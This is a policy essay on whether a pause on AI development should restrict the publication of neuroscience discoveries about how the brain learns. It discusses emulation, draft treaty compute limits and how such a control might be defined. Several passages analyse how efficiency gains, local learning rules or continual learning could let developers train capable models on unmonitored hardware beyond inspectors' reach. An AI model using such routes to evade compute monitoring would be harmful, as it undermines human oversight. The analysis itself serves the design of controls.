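# Restricting the publication of brain learning algorithms during a pause on AI development

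## Why a pause on AI would have to deal with neuroscience

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Some people who fear advanced AI want work on emulation to continue while governments enforce a pause, meaning a halt or cap on the development of more capable general AI. But neuroscientists working towards an emulation may discover how the brain learns, and AI developers could use the discovery to build stronger systems with whatever computing power the pause leaves them. Governments could restrict the publication of such discoveries, much as US law restricts some nuclear information. No known control of this kind covers neuroscience, so anyone designing one has to borrow from other fields.

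### Waiting for emulation

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The paper's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

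Building a brain emulation takes recordings of neurons in a living brain, a map of the neurons and their connections (a connectome, now made mostly by slicing a dead brain and imaging the slices), and a running model with some sort of body to act through. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. They had also mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons. In humans, they had mapped roughly the same volume of brain tissue and fully proofread 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

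A human emulation is therefore probably decades away, and developers of AI built from scratch will not wait for it. That is why the strategy is to pause their work until emulation, or some other safer route, is ready.

*Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the usual reasons for thinking emulation is safer than other AI. An emulation might inherit human motives, people have long experience of understanding human minds, and emulations of worms would give some warning before emulations of people. These reasons are not very secure. Human motives might not survive in a digital environment, and many humans are cruel or untrustworthy. Emulation might also come first without removing the danger from other AI, so the world would have to get through two transitions.

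80,000 Hours also worries that scanning brains at this level of detail could easily yield insight into how they work, and that this insight could be used in brain-inspired AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds. Its profile reaches no firm view on whether speeding up emulation would be good overall.

### Learning rules and credit assignment

The insight from neuroscience most likely to help an AI developer is probably a learning rule, which describes how the connections between neurons change with activity, error or reward.

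Suppose one neuron feeds another through a single connection. The sending neuron has activity x, the connection has a strength, or weight, w, and the receiving neuron has activity y = w × x. If x = 1 and w = 0.5, then y = 0.5. What should happen to w?

A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The connection's strength, w, changes by a small step size times the activities of the two neurons, x and y. If the step size is 0.1, x is 1 and y is 0.5, then w increases by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, from 0.5 to 0.55.

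An error-driven rule also needs a target for the receiving neuron. If the target is 0.2, the change in w is the step size times the error (target minus y) times x, or 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.03, and w falls to 0.47. The neurons and their activity are the same as before, but the weight moves in the opposite direction. After ten steps, the Hebbian weight is about 1.3 and still growing, while the error-driven weight is about 0.3 and approaching 0.2.

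The Hebbian rule uses only quantities present at the connection. The error has to come from elsewhere, which becomes hard in a larger network. If a third neuron is added between the other two, the signal passes through a weight w₁ and then a weight w₂ before it reaches the output. The correct change to w₁ is then the step size times the error times w₂ times x. The first connection therefore cannot change correctly without information about the strength of the second. If w₂ is negative, a change to w₁ calculated without it will make the error worse.

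To learn, a brain has to work out which of its trillions of connections to change, and in which direction. This is called the credit assignment problem. AI engineers solve it with backpropagation, an algorithm that computes the error at the output and passes it back through the network weight by weight. Many neuroscientists doubt that the cortex does exactly this, since it seems to require a backward pathway that mirrors the strength of every forward connection. Researchers do not yet know what the cortex does instead, or how useful the answer would be to AI.

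Emulation researchers have to address how the brain learns if their emulations are to be useful. A model with fixed weights can respond for a while, but it cannot remember tomorrow what it worked out today. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade brain models on plasticity, from completely static networks to ones in which connections grow and disappear, and on learning horizon, from seconds to years. To do months of research, an emulation of a person would need to be near the top of both scales.

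Researchers might be able to emulate a brain without understanding its learning algorithm. They could copy the machinery of each synapse so faithfully that the model learns, even if nobody knows how all those local changes add up to good credit assignment. 80,000 Hours leans toward this view, suggesting that scanning and simulation will limit progress more than a lack of neuroscientific knowledge will. But researchers could stop, copy and alter a working model at will, which would make it about the best tool anyone could have for working out the algorithm.

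An AI developer also needs much less than someone trying to emulate a whole brain, because borrowing a learning rule doesn't require a particular person's wiring. A partial emulation (a model of some part or function of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build one) would be enough. A learning-algorithm discovery, meaning a finding specific enough to write down as a working machine-learning method, could easily come years before the first whole brain emulation. Transfer, the use of such a discovery to make AI more capable or cheaper to train, would then happen in the middle of the pause.

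### What a pause would limit

The most detailed public design for a pause is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and the pause could last decades. The treaty mainly relies on limiting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The last column below shows how long each amount of compute would take on sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

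| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

Further training of models that predate the agreement is capped lower, at 10²³ FLOP. The top limit is strict, given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

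Nobody would also be allowed to keep more than sixteen H100s, or other chips of equal capacity, outside monitored facilities. This would make the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Somebody training in secret on an unmonitored cluster would therefore need two years to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues call such a training run "somewhat impractical".

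The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and a training run as any process that optimises such a system's parameters by gradient-based or other search methods. On a plain reading, these definitions cover a human emulation and the process of fitting it to brain recordings. The draft lets its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but emulation would need its own exemption to continue during the pause.

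### Why a compute limit fails on its own

A model's capability depends on its algorithm as well as its training compute, and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year.

If training efficiency improved about threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the start of the pause would take 10²² a little over four years later, and an unmonitored cluster could train it in a week. A developer who stayed just under the proposed top limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then match a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP by the old methods.

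The coalition could keep lowering the limits, and the draft lets the director of its technical body do so immediately in an emergency. This would work for a while, but if the limits have to fall threefold each year, the sixteen-chip allowance will shrink to a single chip after two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so within another year or two the coalition would have to regulate ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

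Unlike steady progress, sudden jumps in efficiency give no warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, by one estimate. Another gain of that size would shorten a two-year secret training run to about 100 days. Another concern is that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. A discovery about how the cortex assigns credit could lead to a similar jump in deep learning, to a different approach, or to neither.

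The threefold rate may not hold during a pause, because it comes from years when a large, rich field was free to experiment on big clusters, and a pause would end that. The draft would also restrict research on AI training methods directly, with the aim of causing "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". But the better those restrictions worked, the more neuroscience would stand out as one of the few fields still openly publishing new ideas about learning.

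The list of approved techniques blocks some uses of brain-derived methods. A company that wanted to use a new one in a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show its code to inspectors, who would refuse it. But the list has no effect on smaller runs, secret runs, or runs in countries outside the agreement, and a large gain in efficiency would matter most in those cases. Inspectors also cannot recall a published paper, although they can find and count chips.

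### What is in force in December 2026

No pause of this kind exists. There are calls to slow down, several bills, and some voluntary commitments.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier. It also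 called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Amodei should not be counted as a supporter of the strategy described above.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that it is voluntary and creates no legal rules.

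Congress has passed none of the AI proposals before it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The licence would cover a model's release but not its training. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

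SAFE, a bill that is still a discussion draft, comes closest to a pause. It would let a federal AI office limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on capabilities would still hold if a company found a much more efficient algorithm, but only for companies the office supervises. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

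Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that after a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Neither side agreed to limit AI training.

### The decisions a control would require

A government that wanted to keep discoveries about the brain from undermining a pause on AI would first have to judge whether they were likely enough to advance AI to justify restricting them. It would then have to define which findings the restriction covered, in terms that working neuroscientists could apply, and it would need the legal power to enforce it. The strongest model is US atomic energy law, which classifies information in a defined category from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Other legal powers cover less, and free-speech law limits all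 of them.

Officials would also have to read the results and decide what to do with each one. Biologists have tried this with research that others could misuse, and their experience is the best guide to how a review of neuroscience would work. The officials would need to estimate how long it would take another laboratory to make a withheld discovery independently. They would also have to consider how much secrecy would slow emulation research, since a control that delays emulation more than it delays AI would make the pause less useful.

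## Judging whether a brain discovery would advance AI

People who fear that discoveries about the brain would advance AI mostly base their argument on what emulation research has to involve, while those who doubt it mostly point out that neuroscience has contributed very little to AI in recent years.

### Why partial emulations might help AI first

Some supporters of a long pause would welcome a finished emulation and still think that research towards one is harmful by default. Their argument runs like this:

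1. A useful emulation has to learn. A model that matched a person for thirty seconds and then drifted would do little that a language model cannot already do.
2. Researchers will approach a whole emulation by degrees, so they will have partial emulations, or the means to make them, years earlier.
3. A partial emulation can contain some of what makes brains capable without what makes people humane.
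4. AI developers can take such a model, or the methods behind it, and train it into something more powerful.
5. Emulation research therefore adds to the danger until it succeeds almost completely, and most projects that make progress will stop short of that.

Learning is clearly necessary, but it is also what emulation researchers are furthest from understanding. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical assessment, the equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds are well established, but nobody has tried to work out the full rules for how even one type of neuron changes over hours and days. The human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron.

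The highest-resolution imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapses changing in a living brain. Researchers could instead grow neurons in a dish for one to three months, stimulate them, fix them chemically and read out their molecular state, which would capture each neuron at a single moment. The assessment estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Researchers are therefore unlikely to discover a learning rule by accident in a scanning project. They would have to look for one deliberately or guess it from existing data.

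Progress will almost certainly be gradual. Scanners will work on mouse brains before human ones, and researchers will model a small piece of cortex before they model all of it. They will also have gaps in their data, and the easiest way to fill them is to train the model until it performs well. This training adds abilities that didn't come from the scans, and making a model perform well is much easier than making it resemble a particular human. Another reason a model could probably have a brain's abilities without its motives is that the cortex seems to use much the same learning process throughout, while innate drives depend on many small, specialised groups of cells elsewhere.

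The claim that AI developers can use partial emulations is the least certain. They could run the emulation itself or extract its algorithm. A pause would make running it difficult. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, each holding roughly 4.3 million neurons. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen chips unmonitored, enough to hold about 69 million neurons, roughly a mouse brain. A developer who wanted to enlarge a mouse's cortex a thousandfold and train the result would need monitored chips.

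Extracting the algorithm would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to understand the brain model. Engineers can read every weight and activation in a language model, yet they still cannot explain most of what it does. A faithful copy of a brain might be just as hard to understand.

Even if AI developers could use a partial emulation, a given project might add little to what they can already read, which includes tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A connectome also shows connections at only one moment, so it doesn't show how they formed.

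An emulation could be useful even if the brain contains nothing new to AI developers. A pause forbids systems that developers may already know how to build, and the main attraction of an emulation is that people might trust it. This weakens a reply from defenders of the argument, who ask why anyone would want an emulation in that case.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as a simplified model of neurons. The best later example of a brain discovery carrying over to AI comes from research on vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells that respond to the same edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the Neocognitron (1980), a network with alternating layers of the two kinds of cells. *The Forward-Backward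 Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural networks and how they learn, counts the Neocognitron as a design that biology actually constrained.

Modern convolutional networks kept the Neocognitron's layered layout but replaced its local learning rule with backpropagation. They also apply one set of weights at every position in the image, which a brain has no obvious way to do. The network that made this approach dominant in image recognition came in 2012, about fifty years after the experiments on cats.

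In other famous cases, the idea went from AI to neuroscience or arose in both fields. Temporal-difference learning trains a system to predict future reward by correcting each prediction with the one that follows it. Richard Sutton developed it in the 1980s from animal psychology and dynamic programming, a branch of mathematics. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues later showed, in 1997, that dopamine neurons behave much as the algorithm predicts. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argues that in the standard examples, ideas have moved mainly from AI to neuroscience.

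Replay, in which an AI system stores its past moves and trains on them repeatedly, is a similar case. Long-Ji Lin described the technique in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported replay in the brains of sleeping rats. DeepMind used the technique in its 2015 Atari-playing system, and the system's developers called it biologically inspired because cells in the hippocampus repeat their daytime activity during rest.

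The label "brain-inspired" is a poor guide to what makes a system work. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network with a slow module and a fast one, modelled on the different speeds at which brain regions operate. It scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI puzzles, surprisingly good for a model of its size. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and got nearly the same results. Most of the performance came from a loop in which the model refined its answer several times, and from training on many altered copies of the puzzles.

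*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies the major innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. It estimates neuroscience's contribution at 20 per cent over the field's whole history, about 5 per cent over the past fifteen years, and almost nothing in the last five. Neuroscience contributed nothing to better optimisers, training recipes or data selection.

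The record is good evidence about ordinary neuroscience papers but weaker evidence about a working account of how the cortex assigns credit, because neuroscientists have never had one.

### How brain-like learning rules perform

Theorists have proposed many rules that a brain might use in place of backpropagation, and engineers have tested them. Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule strictly local if it sends no error signal back through the network. Hebbian learning is strictly local, and so is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Other rules send errors back, but by a route more plausible for a brain than an exact mirror of the forward connections.

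In a search that ended in June 2026, Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on a GPT-class language model or on the full version of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The timing rule is the closest thing to a learning rule that biologists have measured in real synapses. Its best-known result is 95 per cent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, an easy test on which backpropagation exceeds 99 per cent.

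Geoffrey Hinton proposed a more recent local method, Forward-Forward, in 2022. Each layer learns by itself to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fake ones. A 2025 variant was the first to train on ImageNet. It named the right category 26 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for a standard network trained with backpropagation.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives two reasons why Forward-Forward falls further behind as networks get deeper. All the layers learn at once, so each layer's input keeps changing as the layers below it change. The deeper layers also come to represent every input in nearly the same way, so extra layers help little. The proofs hold only near the start of training, and they give an upper limit on the error without showing that the error must be that large. But if the diagnosis is right, a developer could not fix the method by making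 the network bigger, which is how most AI methods improve.

Rules that send errors back do much better. Product feedback alignment and Weight Mirror, which learn a separate backward pathway, come within about half a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, have since filled one of the gaps that the survey recorded. In their network, each layer's activity is compared with a prediction from the layer below, and the mismatches drive learning. Training works in steps:

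- The network processes an image and settles on an answer.
- The algorithm nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer and lets the whole network settle again.
- It then nudges the output slightly away from the correct answer and lets the network settle once more.
- Each connection changes according to the difference between the two nudged states, which it can measure locally.

As the nudge shrinks, these changes approach the ones that backpropagation would compute. Kerjan and colleagues' ten-layer network had the right category among its top five guesses 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent when trained with backpropagation. Both figures are well below the 93 per cent that a common 2015 design achieves. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks.

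Tests on language are rarer. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model mostly without backpropagation, by probing the weights at random and measuring the effect. The method does not come from the brain, but it gives some idea of how hard backpropagation is to replace. The paper measured the model's performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

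| Method | Test | Score | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward (2025 variant) | ImageNet, first guess | 26.2% | 76.2%, different network |
| Product feedback alignment (best variant) | ImageNet, first guess, 18 layers | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, first guess, 50 layers | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | ImageNet, top five guesses, 10 layers | 86.8% | 87.8% |
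| Split forward gradients | WikiText-103, perplexity | 386.7 | 149.6 |

Brain-like learning rules perform better the more closely their corrections match those of backpropagation. But a rule that imitates backpropagation has no obvious way to learn more from each example, and it usually needs more compute. One version of predictive coding matched backpropagation on small images but used about 100 times as much compute. Kerjan and colleagues mention a 2025 reformulation that made simulations of predictive coding more than 100 times faster, so these compute requirements can fall quickly. But nobody has yet shown a brain-like rule that would let an AI developer do more with a fixed number of operations.

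These scores do not capture the risk that a developer could use a new algorithm to train AI on hardware that inspectors were not looking for. Backpropagation suits chips built for large, synchronised matrix calculations, which inspectors would count during a pause. A local learning rule might run well on analogue hardware, or across many machines with slow links between them. A developer could then accept a loss in efficiency to avoid detection.

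All these rules are also guesses, so a rule that neuroscientists actually found in the cortex could score better or worse.

### What the brain's efficiency implies

People usually expect the cortex to do better because humans learn from so little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. DeepSeek-V3 trained on almost 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, about a hundred thousand times as much language.

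The brain shows that a physical system can become generally intelligent without reading the internet, but not that it can do so with less compute. A method that needs a hundredth of the examples but does a hundred times as much work on each would save nothing under a limit on operations. The brain may well learn this way, since it goes on processing its experiences long after they happen.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that matching the brain's cognitive work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twenty years at that rate gives a rough total of 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and is under the draft treaty's top limit of 10²⁴. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could perform 6 × 10²³ operations in about fifteen months.

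That should worry anyone designing a pause, because it suggests that unmonitored compute might be enough for human-level learning, given the right algorithm. But the estimate is extremely uncertain: Carlsmith's range extends a hundredfold in each direction, so the time on sixteen chips could be anywhere from five days to 125 years. The calculation also starts at birth, which leaves out the hundreds of millions of years over which evolution shaped the newborn brain. A developer who knew only the adult learning rule would still have to find a starting structure for it to work on.

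If a model needed only a handful of examples to learn, it could also keep learning after its release and pick up abilities that nobody had tested it for, with no large training run for inspectors to find.

### Putting a size on a discovery

Suppose a discovery lets developers reach the same capability with 1/k of the compute. If ordinary progress triples efficiency each year, it would take t years to produce the same gain, where 3ᵗ = k, so t = ln k / ln 3.

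| Gain (k) | Years of progress | Old-method equivalent of an unreported 10²² FLOP run | Time for 16 H100s to match an old 10²⁴ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 × 10²² | 1 year |
| 7.2 (the transformer) | 1.8 | 7.2 × 10²² | 100 days |
| 10 | 2.1 | 10²³ | 73 days |
| 100 | 4.2 | 10²⁴ | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 10²⁵ | 18 hours |

It would take a 100-fold gain in training efficiency for a run small enough to need no report to match one that the treaty prohibits. Much smaller gains would matter to a developer working openly. For example, a threefold gain would reduce the compute needed to train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 to the treaty's top limit.

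The threefold rate and the figure for the transformer both come from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, so they do not show how fast methods are improving in late 2026. The study's uncertainty range for the annual rate is roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, which means a 100-fold gain could equal anywhere from 2.8 to 7.8 years of progress. The last two columns of the table do not depend on the annual rate, so an official can work out what a hidden cluster could do from k alone.

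Estimating k for a new method is harder than it looks from the formula, because the method's gains can change with scale. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks was modest in small models but large in big ones. A discovery with the same pattern would improve a secret training run on sixteen chips less than it would improve a large, monitored run.

Even a tenfold gain over a baseline may not be a real advance if the baseline was carelessly tuned. The backpropagation model in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* scored a perplexity of 149.6 (lower is better) with settings matched to the new method, but a separately tuned version reached 75.5.

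### Who is looking for the algorithm

Until recently, few people with large amounts of money were trying to turn neuroscience into AI. In June 2026 the startup Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the company in 2025. It plans to build an in-house laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may be a repeating unit of the cortex. One of its neuroscientists has described the aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

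Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Its stated goal is to cut AI's power use more than tenfold, which need not reduce the number of operations. A chip that did the same arithmetic with less electricity would not weaken limits on training compute, although a secret data centre would be easier to hide if it drew less power. Flourish also plans a model that learns continuously on consumer devices and a memory system that reduces the data needed for training, both of which are more directly relevant to a pause.

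The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has committed comparable sums. Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who is known for work on how the brain recognises faces. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, then promised over $1 billion over ten years for AI research done in close collaboration with Tsao's group. One aim of that research is to build systems that correctly attribute rewards to actions when feedback is sparse, which is the credit assignment problem.

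A control on publication would stop Astera from sharing a discovery, but it would not stop Flourish from using one privately. Astera intends to release its results, data, code and methods as it produces them, and its *Understanding and engineering consciousness* says Astera will be "delighted if others take our ideas and build on them". Flourish could keep a discovery to itself and build products with it, so a government worried about Flourish would also have to restrict the discovery's use.

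Funding levels also give some evidence, though weak, of how likely a brain discovery is to advance AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that if neuroscience were a rich source of AI ideas, the AI industry would be spending heavily on it. The industry spends $100–200 billion a year on research and development, while the world spends only $2–4 billion on the kinds of basic neuroscience that bear on computation. Flourish's $500 million shows that some investors think the brain is worth a bet, but it is at most half a per cent of the industry's annual research budget, and most of the industry still invests elsewhere.

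### The chance of a large discovery during a pause

The same assessment estimates that neuroscience will speed up AI progress by about 3 per cent on average, though the single most likely figure is zero. It also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year left until it arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* states that the appendices, where these numbers appear, are mostly the work of Anthropic's model Claude. The estimates rest on rough judgements about which past ideas drew on knowledge of the brain.

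Using such an average also assumes that AI research continues as normal, but a pause would probably raise neuroscience's share of new ideas.

An average also does not show the chance of rare events, which matters more when deciding whether to restrict publication. The assessment considers the possibility that AI developers are missing something fundamental and that neuroscience is the fastest way to find it. It allows a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery worth five years of progress, which it describes as generous. If each decade is independent, the chance of at least one such discovery in a thirty-year pause is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If the chance per decade is only 5 per cent, the total is still about 14 per cent.

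If training efficiency triples each year, a discovery worth five years of progress would raise it 243-fold. An unreported training run of 10²² FLOP would then match one of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that used the old methods, which is nearly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. One such discovery would undo most of what the compute limits were meant to achieve, while thousands of ordinary papers on the cortex would hardly affect them.

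This favours preparing for a few large discoveries and leaving most of neuroscience unrestricted. It also suggests watching for a strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or a GPT-class language model with comparable compute, a result that Al Mubasher and Awad say would make them revise their conclusion. Such a result would not itself threaten a pause, since developers already have backpropagation, but it would show that brain-like learning works at scale. A government that had no control ready by then would be starting late.

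## Deciding which findings to control

Before a government can restrict a few large discoveries, it has to define them well enough for a laboratory to recognise one among its own results. The definition will usually be applied by a neuroscientist with a draft paper, who may know little about machine learning. If it is vague, the regulator will receive everything that cautious laboratories write about the cortex and nothing from less cautious ones.

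The closest model for such a definition is Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, which deals with research on AI.

### What the draft treaty restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues list four kinds of Restricted Research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing resources it needs
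- methods for training AI across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft treaty's technical body would sort this research into two classes, Controlled Research and Banned Research, but the draft has no test for deciding which class a piece of research belongs in. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the technical body review it. They would have to prevent Banned Research and could not encourage or share it, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. These duties fall on governments, so each country would need its own laws to bind laboratories and journals.

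Neither class suits neuroscience well. Emulation researchers need to know how the brain learns, so banning the study of that question would stop part of the work that the pause is supposed to allow. But the draft restricts publishing only for Banned Research. Officials would look at Controlled Research, and scientists could then publish it. Controlling brain discoveries would require a class in between, so that research could continue while governments held back some of the results. Scher (2026) suggests a step in this direction in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Organisations doing controlled research would submit their results before publication, and officials would check that none of the work was banned.

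The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A laboratory studying memory loss would seem to qualify. But it could lose the exemption if it discovered how the cortex assigns credit, because the exemption depends on the research's results, not its purpose. The laboratory could not have predicted this when it started. The draft does require governments to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

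It is unclear whether Article VIII already covers a finding of this kind. A learning rule measured in a mouse is not a method for training general-purpose AI until somebody develops it into one. The article also extends to AI paradigms other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues' notes list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among those the coalition might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics is an odd inclusion, because it is a way of measuring brains rather than an AI paradigm. Adding it by name would restrict the maps that emulation researchers need, but a physiologist who worked out how cortical synapses learn could still publish.

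In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could extend the boundary immediately, but the extension would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If either country withheld approval, a laboratory whose discovery had prompted the extension could publish once it lapsed.

Later work has not made the definition much more precise. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft treaty, describes the restricted work as research that increases general-purpose AI capabilities or advances distributed training. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries obey restrictions on research, but leaves open which research they should restrict.

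### Learning and steering

A theory of how the brain is organised could help narrow the definition. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. It produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes fix most of its circuits, which run reflexes and innate drives such as hunger, and send signals that train the rest of the brain.

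In machine-learning terms, the learning subsystem is a network and its training algorithm, and the steering subsystem supplies the reward function, which scores the network's behaviour. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. On Byrnes's account, the difference comes from what each animal's steering subsystem rewards.

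Counts of cell types are consistent with this. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain, which show the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. The cortex mostly repeats the same types, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more identical units. But a count of cell types does not show what the cells compute, and some of the variety has nothing to do with motives. For example, swallowing needs a brainstem circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles.

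If Byrnes is right, a connectome reveals little about how the cortex learns. The connections in an adult cortex are mostly the result of learning, like the weights of a trained language model. Someone with the weights can run the model, but the weights do not include the program that trained it. The cortex is also fairly uniform, so researchers can study its learning process in a small sample, as they have for decades, and a map of the whole cortex would mostly repeat what such samples show.

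The steering subsystem is less uniform, because each circuit does its own job. Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show which groups connect to which, so researchers could pick the most important ones to study.

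Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem before the cortex. If they understand the cortex first, AI developers may be able to build a powerful brain-like learner without knowing how to make it compassionate. He also thinks social instincts are not essential to intelligence, since some people with very little empathy are highly capable. A map of the hypothalamus might therefore help make AI safer without making it much more powerful.

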